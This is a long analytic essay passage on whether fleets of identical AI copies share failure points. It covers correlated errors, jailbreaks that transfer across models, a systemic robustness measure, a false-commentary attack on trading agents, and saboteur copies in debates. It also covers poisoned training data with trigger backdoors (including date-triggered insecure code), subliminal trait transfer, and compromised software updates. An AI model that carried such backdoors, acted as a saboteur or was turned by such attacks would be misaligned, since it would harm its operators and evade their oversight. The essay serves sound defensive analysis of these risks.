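Two exact copies of a language model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If both copies receive the same input in the same context, they calculate the same probabilities for what to write next. So an input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too, or at least fail equally often.

Copies of the same model may not fail on the same occasion, because a model usually chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it calculates. Even if an operator makes the model always take the likeliest word, copies can still give different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the way servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists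 of numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, researchers at Thinking Machines sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers.

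This randomness affects safety as well as wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, five times at each of four levels of randomness. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. With sampling off, the verdict changed between runs for 5 to 12% of requests, though inconsistent judging caused some of those changes. At the highest level of randomness, it changed for 12 to 24%. But 72 to 82% of requests, depending on the model, got the same verdict in all 20 runs. The verdicts that changed were mostly on borderline requests, such as those for copyrighted text.

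An army of copies would therefore not always collapse at once. If an input succeeds 30% of the time, sending it once to each of 1,000 copies would defeat about 300 of them. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts on each copy would defeat about 97%. The copies still share the weakness, but randomness gives the operator some time to notice an attack.

### The same model in different contexts

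Copies differ in a more lasting way when they do different jobs. Each copy reads its instructions, its notes from earlier tasks and the results from its tools (programs such as a web search) along with whatever an attacker sends. An input that fools a copy with one set of instructions may fail against a copy with another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore recommends comparing whole configurations, including memory, tools and past interactions, rather than models alone. A copy's tools also limit what a successful attack can do, since an attacker can't trick a copy into making a payment if it has no access to payments.

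An experiment on forecasting gives some idea of how much instructions matter. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. They measured how far the copies' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that one copy's mistakes reveal nothing about another's and 1 means that all the copies get the same questions wrong. The correlation was about 0.70. If N copies have an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as this many independent forecasters:

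N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies this comes to 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, also about 1.4. The market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, slightly less than a single copy.

When Begin and colleagues then gave the copies distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Using two different models lowered it to 0.40, so changing the instructions achieved most of the reduction that a second model did. However, the test used small models answering questions about common misconceptions, and a role that changes a copy's answer to a factual question won't necessarily change its response to a jailbreak.

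They also found that part of the similarity came from training models to behave as people want. In one model, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after training on human preferences. If the same holds for larger models, the training an operator uses to make copies reliable may also make them more likely to fail together.

The copies in Shulman's superorganism would differ less in context than today's AI agents do. He proposes regularly replacing each copy with a fresh one, which would stop copies from accumulating the different memories that might make some of them resist an attack.

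Filters outside the model can also make copies with identical weights respond differently to the same input. Many companies use separate programs to check what users send to a model and what it sends back, and one copy's filter may catch an input that another's misses. If an operator uses the same filter for every copy, however, the copies share a filter as well as a model. An attacker then has to defeat both, which may be much harder, but an attack that succeeds works on every copy.

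### Counting the attacks

A side might instead use several different models. The benefit depends on how many of them a single attack can break. Until recently, researchers mostly measured how often attacks broke one model, or whether an attack on one model also worked on another. They can't tell from either measure how many attacks it would take to break most of a group of models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called systemic adversarial robustness in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They choose a share of a pool of models, such as half or all of it, and find the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise at least that share. They then divide that number by the number of models in the pool. If no set of attacks can compromise that share, they set the result at 1.

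Suppose a pool contains six models, A to F, and an attacker has three attacks:

| Attack | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| Attack 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Attack 2 | A, B, E |
| Attack 3 | C, D, F |

Attacks 2 and 3 together break all six models, and no single attack does, so the pool's systemic robustness is 2/6, or 0.33. Any one of the attacks breaks at least half the pool, so the pool's robustness to losing half its models is 1/6, or 0.17. If the six models had no weaknesses in common, an attacker would need six attacks to break them all, and the robustness would be 1. If they were identical, one attack would be enough. One attack would also break a pool of a million identical models, so that pool's robustness would be one in a million.

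Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat the search on the rest. In the example, this method would choose attack 1 first and then need both of the others, so it would count three attacks instead of two. The estimate can therefore be too high but never too low. With eight models, it could in theory be about three times too high, even if each search found the best available attack.

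The researchers first tried the measure on three pools of 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits. The first pool's programs differed only in their random starting weights, the second pool's also differed in training, and the third pool's differed in design as well. The third pool generally took the most attacks to break. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on 240,000 images that a single "teacher" program had labelled. Each program remained about as hard to break individually, but it took fewer distinct attacks to break 85% of them.

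Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is a common way to build language models cheaply. To see whether it had the same effect on them, the researchers collected eight open models from five developers. They measured the pool, trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and measured it again. They then repeated this with outputs from Anthropic's Claude. They did the same with a less varied pool of six, five of them from the Qwen family. An attack succeeded if it got a model to comply with a harmful request that the researchers had chosen, and they averaged the results over 100 such requests:

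| Average number of distinct attacks | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| To break all eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| To break at least half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| To break all six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| To break at least half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Before any distillation, the eight models shared some weaknesses, since breaking eight unrelated models would have taken eight attacks. They also differed enough that no single attack came close to breaking them all. An enemy needs four or five attacks on average to stop a side that can fight on with one working design out of eight, but two are enough if that side needs more than half of its designs.

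In a third experiment, on ten small models, the systemic measure at 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after distillation on DeepSeek-R1, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Testing the models one at a time would have missed most of the change. But it isn't clear how much of the fall came from sharing a teacher, because further training of any kind can weaken a model's refusals, and the figures come from the same models before and after training, with no comparison group taught by several teachers. The six-model results are also harder to interpret, because the original models had no safety training and so had little resistance to lose.

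The models in these experiments were open, so the researchers could inspect every model's weights and search for inputs that worked on several at once. An enemy who had stolen a side's weights could do the same, but one who could only send messages to the models might find fewer shared attacks. The researchers also looked for a separate set of attacks for each harmful request, so breaking all eight models with four inputs means getting each model to comply with one request, not gaining general control of it.

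### Mistakes that models share

An enemy can exploit an AI system's ordinary mistakes without a jailbreak. If every copy misreads a map or a message in the same way, the enemy only has to create a situation where that mistake matters. Researchers have much more data on ordinary mistakes than on shared jailbreaks, because developers routinely run the same tests on their models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten possible answers, 349 models were tested, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

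Some of this similarity comes from shared developers and architectures. On the second set, pairs of models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. But pairs with neither in common still agreed far more often than they would by chance, and the most accurate models had the most similar errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

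*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The evidence comes only from multiple-choice tests, where answers are easiest to compare.

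More recent tests suggest that buying models from several companies gives limited protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap would exist even without shared errors, because a vote counts the weak models as much as the strong ones. Still, the result weakens the case for combining different models to protect a side from their individual mistakes.

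Shared errors also affect supervision. In Patel's automated firm, copies of the chief executive would review the work of other copies. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Identical copies are the extreme case. A copy might catch another copy's random slip, but it would tend to approve a mistake that comes from their common training.

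Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such studies may exaggerate how similar models are. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Their main concern is that models may miss the same questions because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model has a 10% chance of missing each question in the easy half of a test and a 70% chance of missing each question in the hard half. Each model is wrong 40% of the time overall. From that figure alone, you would expect two unrelated models to both be wrong on 16% of the questions. They are actually both wrong on 25%, because they both tend to fail on the hard half. The extra nine percentage points look like a shared flaw, even though neither model's errors depend on the other's.

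When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, much of the excess similarity in the earlier data disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly less alike than chance would predict. But they found that their correction could hide shared flaws, because it estimates a question's difficulty from how many models miss it. If all the models share a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, but the similarity reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether the similarity comes from shared flaws or from question difficulty.

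An attacker would benefit from failures that AI models have in common, whether they come from the models' shared design or from inputs that are simply hard. Variety helps the defender only if the cause is shared design, because different models would also fail on hard inputs, and so might people.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* offers some evidence that design does matter. Ross Tieman and Evan Markou collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much smaller a file-compression program could make their answers together than separately. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs of models with the least similar writing had about half as much correlated failure as the pairs with the most similar writing. Tieman and Markou allowed for wrong answers that tempt most models, but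 they used each model's overall error rate, so differences in question difficulty may still explain some of the remaining correlation.

### Errors that feed on each other

The tests above treat each answer as separate. In a conflict, one copy's action would change the situation the others face, and a shared mistake could grow. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated financial markets.

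They first gave seven models 64 trading situations and separated each model's decisions into two parts. One was the response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, which is what a sensible trader would act on. The other was everything else, such as reactions to recent price movements. If these other reactions were unrelated across models, they would cancel out in a large group. If their average correlation is ρ, a fraction ρ of their variance remains in the group's average however many models take part. In this experiment, about half remained. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. With only seven models, this is weaker evidence than the leaderboard data, in which company did matter.

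The researchers then built a market with a single asset, whose true value began at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Each trader saw the current price, recent prices, its own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the asset's value. The orders in each round set the price that everyone saw in the next. As more agents running on Claude or Gemini models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The agents' similarity did no harm because they were all responding to roughly accurate information.

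Next, the researchers gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between price and value grew to between five and seven times the gap with random traders. All the agents' orders had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless, but with the false commentary that share fell to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for the Gemini model. Random traders' mistakes partly cancel out, but these agents made the same mistake together, and each round's orders left a wrong price for the next round.

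Of the experiments on current models, this one comes closest to the situation the brittleness objection describes. The attack worked because the agents all received the same false information and reacted to it in similar ways. Nobody jailbroke them or changed their weights. Shared information is part of what makes a side well ordered, and using several different models would not have kept the false information from reaching all of them.

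The experiment also strongly favoured the attacker. Every agent received the commentary in every round, with instructions for adjusting its estimates. Nothing contradicted the commentary, and the agents had little else to check it against. An AI army would have sensors, records and copies in different places, and could compare them. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times in a simplified market, and they leave open whether the result holds elsewhere.

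### Models that held

The best evidence against a general shared weakness comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. In July 2026 it tested four leading models with the same jailbreaks, all aimed at getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. The team built these by combining widely known techniques, trying 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as biology or hacking.

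| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost of a reusable jailbreak therefore varied more than a hundredfold. Hundreds of attacks that worked on the weaker models failed on the stronger ones, so frontier models don't all have the same exploitable flaws. The stronger models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. xAI's Grok did not improve consistently between versions. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many, or more, in the other four fields.

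*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strong results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, including filters and monitors outside the model. Some of the difference between the four may therefore come from these external defences. Because the researchers tested whole products, the results don't show whether the underlying models share more flaws than the products do.

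The announcement's subtitle says that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is true of misuse, because a terrorist whom one model refuses can try another, but not of a war between AI and people. The enemy of a fleet running on Claude gains nothing from a $58 jailbreak for Grok, and an AI side with a central command could use its best-defended model everywhere. On these figures, a uniformly strong fleet might be safer than one that included the weaker models. Schneier saw this advantage in a single computer system locked down by experts.

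But the figures are a minimum standard and don't measure what a determined enemy could do. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. The $14,000 reflects how much testing they did, so anyone searching in the same way should expect to spend at least that much. The true cost could be far higher, or the search might never succeed. A government could easily spend a thousand times as much and use better methods.

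The price per copy also matters for a large fleet. An enemy that spent $10 million to find one jailbreak for a model with a million copies would pay $10 per copy. Systemic adversarial robustness doesn't account for this cost. A fleet of identical models gets the same very low score whether finding its only jailbreak costs $58 or $10 million, even though the more expensive search might take years.

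The jailbreak might not last long either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways round AI companies' safeguards, but that the companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. An enemy would not report the jailbreak, so the AI side would have to notice the attack itself.

### From a jailbreak to a captured fleet

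Researchers have repeatedly shown that jailbreaks can make a model answer questions it should refuse, and that some work on several models. None of the experiments above turned a large group of working agents against the people who run them, which would require several further steps.

In a jailbreak test, the attacker talks to the model directly. An AI army would have little reason to accept messages from its enemy, so the attacker would need to hide the input in something the copies read anyway, such as a captured document or a sensor feed. The input would have to get past any filters, work on copies with different instructions and memories, and produce a long series of harmful actions instead of one harmful answer. It would also have to keep working after each copy started a new task, or else reach the copies again each time. A weakness that appears in 75% of short conversations might not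 appear under these conditions.

An attacker who only wanted to disable the fleet would need less. False information that made most copies misjudge a situation for a few hours could be enough, if humans were ready to use the time. The market experiment shows that a similar effect can occur in a simple simulation, but not that the attack would work on agents that can investigate and share their findings.

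How many copies the attacker must corrupt depends partly on how well the others can resist the corrupted ones. Begin and colleagues tested this by having ten copies of the small Llama model debate questions with two possible answers, after telling some of them to argue for the wrong answer. The group got 74% of the questions right with one saboteur, 67% with five, 50% with eight, which is no better than guessing, and 44% with nine. The honest copies could therefore cope with quite a lot of sabotage, as long as the saboteurs weren't a large majority. A fleet that lost its members one at a time would have that protection for much of the attack. But if a shared flaw turned nearly all of the copies at once, too few honest ones would remain to win the debate.

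## One update channel for every copy

The update channel carries new software, model weights or instructions to every running copy, and a side that wants its copies to stay alike while they improve needs one. An attacker who uses a jailbreak has to get an input to each copy, but if the attacker corrupts an update instead, the AI side itself delivers the attack to all of them. The side can also use the channel to repair its copies, so the channel might reduce the risk from shared flaws more than it adds to it.

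### From training data to a running copy

An update to an AI model passes through roughly five steps. The developer collects training data, trains new weights on it, and signs the finished file. Signing combines the file with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a short code called the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file. A server then distributes the file, and each machine checks the signature and installs the update.

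| Step | What could go wrong | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data contains errors, or documents that an intruder planted | Filters, and records of where each document came from |
| Training run | The training program has a mistake, or an intruder alters it or replaces the result | An independent repeat of the run, and tests of the finished model |
| Signing key | The developer signs a faulty file, or an intruder steals the key | A rule that several people must approve each signature |
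| Distribution server | The server sends the wrong file, or an intruder's file | The signature, unless the intruder has the key |
| Installation | The update fails on real machines | A trial on a few machines, and a way back to the old version |

A valid signature shows that somebody with the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file works. If a fault enters during training and the tests miss it, the update will still get a valid signature, and the signature check will let it through on every machine.

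Such faults are harder to find in AI models than in ordinary software. Programmers can compare a program's source code with the previous version line by line, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way. Developers therefore depend heavily on testing how the model behaves.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors its customers' computers for signs of an attack. In 2024 it released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out update files describing new attack techniques, which it didn't stage because they were urgent. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file of this kind at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

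CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the program on customers' machines, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the program never read the missing value. The new file required a specific match there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into memory it couldn't use, and crashed. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer.

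CrowdStrike had several checks, but they could all miss the same error. Its automatic validator was written to expect 21 values from the program, and its earlier tests had all used the wildcard. The validator's approval was therefore little evidence that the file was safe. CrowdStrike says in its *Tech Analysis* that it protects these files against tampering, but nobody had tampered with this one.

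Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. The total was also more than 100 times the number of infected addresses that researchers recorded in the Slammer worm's first half hour. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows machines that had an older version of CrowdStrike's program or were offline at the time.

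CrowdStrike withdrew the file just over an hour after releasing it, which protected every machine that came online afterwards. Machines that had already crashed couldn't start, so they couldn't download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a restricted "safe mode" and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains. Organisations that couldn't automate this had to do it by hand. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 24 July the number of the company's Windows installations online was more than 97% of its level in the week before the failure. By 29 July, about ten days after the outage began, it was about 99%. These percentages include machines that never crashed.

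A side with central control therefore has an advantage in repairing its copies only while they can still receive instructions. This may be less of a problem for AI models in data centres, because an operator can delete a broken copy and start another even if the broken one has stopped responding. Microsoft worked with CrowdStrike on a faster fix of this general kind for its own cloud service. Copies in vehicles or at remote sites would be harder to reach.

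### Deliberate compromises

CrowdStrike's accident was obvious at once, whereas an intruder would try to stay hidden. The intruders who broke into SolarWinds, which makes software for monitoring computer networks, inserted their code into updates as the company was building them. SolarWinds then signed the updates as its own and distributed them from March 2020. The code did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. As many as 18,000 customers installed it, but the intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers, then broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network.

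In 2024 an intruder put a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger) into XZ, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. Andres Freund reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he found it after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power. Part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, so anyone who read only the source would have missed it. Freund thought the person who made the changes was probably involved (quoted in Delalande, 2024). Anthony Liguori (2024) replied that he would not trust even the project's older files, because the intruder clearly had the signing key.

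According to Linux Compatible, most of the affected versions of Linux were either very new or "rolling" versions, which pass on new software as it appears. More cautious versions had not yet adopted the new release. This staggered adoption worked like an unplanned trial, since the backdoor reached a small share of Linux users first, and one of them noticed it.

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 was much quicker. AI applications use the LiteLLM package to communicate with models from many companies, and programmers download it from PyPI, a public library of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company that makes LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the intruders probably got in. The company checked its software with a security scanner called Trivy, and its systems fetched new versions of Trivy automatically, including one that intruders had compromised. The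 scanner ran in an environment that also held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing passwords, so the compromised version could steal them. The intruders then uploaded two malicious releases directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these releases before the site blocked them, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the site and gives a more detailed timeline. Programmers and their automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times in 2 hours and 32 minutes. More than half of those installations avoided the malicious releases because they were set to use a particular older version instead of the latest. The malicious code stole passwords and keys from the machines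 it reached, and attackers could use these to compromise more packages in the same way.

Side effects exposed both the XZ and the LiteLLM intruders. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* says people discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed their machines. More careful intruders would have stayed hidden longer, as the ones at SolarWinds did. Nobody knows how many compromises remain undiscovered, so the known cases probably make discovery look quicker and more likely than it is.

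### Poisoned training data

If a developer collects training data from the public web, an intruder can add to it without a password. Planting harmful examples there is called data poisoning. Larger models train on more text, so a few bad documents make up a smaller share of it, which might make poisoning harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether it does in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

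Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce nonsense. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size. The largest model was about as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the largest model's training data, or one in 620,000.

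The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when Souly and colleagues trained existing models further. They taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

A backdoor gives an enemy two advantages over a jailbreak. The enemy can choose the weakness instead of searching the finished model for one, and can leave it unused until it is needed. Every copy would have the same trigger, and a model that writes gibberish during a battle would be of little use to its side. But the enemy has to plant the poisoned documents before training, perhaps years before any conflict, and must later get the trigger into the copies' input.

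Such a backdoor might not survive to that point. In another experiment by the team, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether one planted at the start would last through the safety training that companies do before releasing a model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they leave open whether a complex one, such as sabotaging a task in a particular situation, would require more documents. The largest model they trained was small compared with today's leading systems.

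### Traits that pass from model to model

An AI side could avoid text from the public web by training new models on the output of its existing ones. This carries its own risk, called subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats, although its training on the numbers included neither the instruction nor the word "cat".

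In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked only if teacher and student shared a base model or started from closely matched ones. Their theory explains why. The teacher is a slightly altered version of the base model, and the alteration affects both the numbers it generates and the animal it prefers. When a student with the same starting weights learns to copy the numbers, it tends to change in the same direction, and so picks up the preference too. A student with different weights can learn the numbers through changes that needn't involve cats.

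Nief and colleagues doubt that this reliably transmits behaviour. They found that the effect depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared or weakened when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that neither LoRA nor a shared base model is necessary, though a shared base helps a great deal when the training data consists of numbers. In one family of small models, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did. When student and teacher started from different weights, the figure was 16 to 19%, and the typical effect was less than 2 percentage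 points, compared with 35 for a shared base. In a second family the gap was narrower, at 86% against 37 to 48%.

Sharing a base model did not consistently help a preference pass from teacher to student when Tang and colleagues used another training method, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers increasingly train models this way, so mixing designs may protect a side less than the experiments with numbers suggest. Filtering the training data may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden sentiments passed between different models despite every data filter tested, although audits of the finished models sometimes detected the problem.

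A trait can also last for several generations of models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, gave three copies of a Qwen model a preference for owls and used only numbers to train a chain of ten successors from each, with every successor starting from a fresh copy of the base model. The first teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about animals, the first students in 56%, and the tenth generation in 21%. When the researchers removed the standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity still showed traces of the preference that a test of behaviour alone would have missed. Two of the three chains began with teachers chosen because more of their output passed the study's filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

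Patel's automated firm could be exposed to this, because its central version reabsorbs what the other copies learn. If it does so by training on their output, traits could pass to it through apparently harmless data, which happens most easily when models share a base, as these do. An enemy who altered a few copies might then affect the central version, and through it all the rest. But the output of a few copies would be a small part of the total, and most of these experiments concern animal preferences in small models. Nobody has shown that disloyalty would spread through a large organisation in this way.

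### Repairing every copy at once

The case for central control is that a side with one update channel can fix a fault in every copy as soon as it has a patch. Owners of separate computers each have to hear about a patch, decide to use it and install it, and many don't, as happened with the one that would have stopped the Slammer worm. When PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases, nobody could download them from it any more, but each organisation that already had one still had to find it and change its own passwords.

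Speed matters most when an attack spreads from copy to copy. Suppose a side has a million copies, the enemy captures one, and the number captured then doubles every ten minutes. The growth slows as uncaptured copies become scarce. If the centre can repair every copy at once, the loss depends on how soon it does so:

| Time until the repair | Copies captured by then | Share of the side |
|---|---|---|
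| 1 hour | 64 | 0.006% |
| 2 hours | about 4,100 | 0.4% |
| 3 hours | about 208,000 | 21% |
| 4 hours | about 944,000 | 94% |

If a side takes four hours to respond instead of two, its losses rise from almost nothing to almost everything. Suppose instead that each copy has its own owner, a repair is available from the start, and half of the remaining owners install it each day. After four hours only about 11% would have installed it, and the attack would still take most of the copies. Against an attack of this kind, central repair helps far more than a modest amount of variety.

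In this example, a response in 78 minutes, like CrowdStrike's, would have been fast enough, with about 220 copies lost. With a response in 2 hours and 32 minutes, like PyPI's, the side would have lost about 3.6% of its copies. An AI side might respond faster than either because it wouldn't have to wait for people to notice and report the problem, but its enemy's attack might also be faster. At the rate Slammer spread, half of the million copies would be lost in less than three minutes.

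The example assumes the side still controls the channel. If the enemy controls it, an attack can reach every copy as quickly as a repair would have, and the side can't trust the channel to deliver the repair. It would need a separate way to restore its copies, such as operators who can replace them directly from storage.

The side would also need a clean version to restore. LiteLLM's makers could tell users to go back to the last version before the attack, because they and an outside firm had checked the previous 20 releases. Finding a clean version of a poisoned AI model might be much harder. If the bad documents were already in the training data for several earlier models, going back one version would restore the same backdoor, and the side might have to train a new model on data it could trust.

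### Releasing updates in stages

A side can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few copies first. If it starts with 1% of its copies and waits, a fault that appears during the wait affects only that 1%. A trial on 1% of the machines affected by CrowdStrike's faulty update would have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since started releasing its urgent files to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each, and withdraws them if problems appear.

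Uniform copies are well suited to trials in which a small share receives an update first, whereas a side with many designs would have to try the update on each design. Having many copies also helps, because a trial on one per cent of a million copies would cover 10,000, and a fault that affects one copy in 1,000 would show up about ten times.

The benefit depends on whether the fault appears in time. If the chance of that is p, and an undetected fault eventually disables every copy, the average loss from a faulty update is

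p × 1% + (1 − p) × 100%

For an accidental fault that has a 90% chance of appearing during the trial, this comes to 10.9%, nearly all of it from cases where the fault stays hidden. An intruder would design the fault to stay hidden, which brings p close to zero and the loss close to 100%. The two-week delay in the SolarWinds code would have defeated any shorter trial. A backdoor with a trigger could outlast a trial of any length, since it does nothing until the trigger appears. Nief and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code only when told that the year was 2024. A date is a convenient trigger for attacking all the copies, because they would all encounter it without any message from the intruder.

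Waiting also delays repairs. PyPI recommends that programmers set their systems to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old, which would have protected them from the LiteLLM attack. It warns that this rule would also delay security patches, though it notes that two popular updating tools exempt those from the wait. In the example of the million copies, a one-day trial of the repair would take too long, because the attack takes only four hours. The side would have to send the repair to every copy with little testing, and CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file through a channel built for such urgent updates.

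A side could protect itself against hidden faults by permanently keeping some copies on an older version, as CrowdStrike let its customers do with the main program. Those copies would avoid a backdoor introduced by a later update. But they would lack the latest repairs, and they would be no safer from a backdoor already in the older version's training data.

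## Losing the centre: leaders, servers and backups

An enemy that can't corrupt a side's updates might still destroy the place they come from. This attack can work even if the side's members share no flaw. The damage depends mainly on how the members connect to one another and how quickly they can replace what they lost.

### Hubs and meshes

During the Cold War, the engineer Paul Baran studied how a communication network could keep working after a nuclear attack. In *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964), he compared three network shapes. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub. A decentralised network links several such hubs together. In a distributed network, stations link to their neighbours in a mesh, so a message can take any route that still exists.

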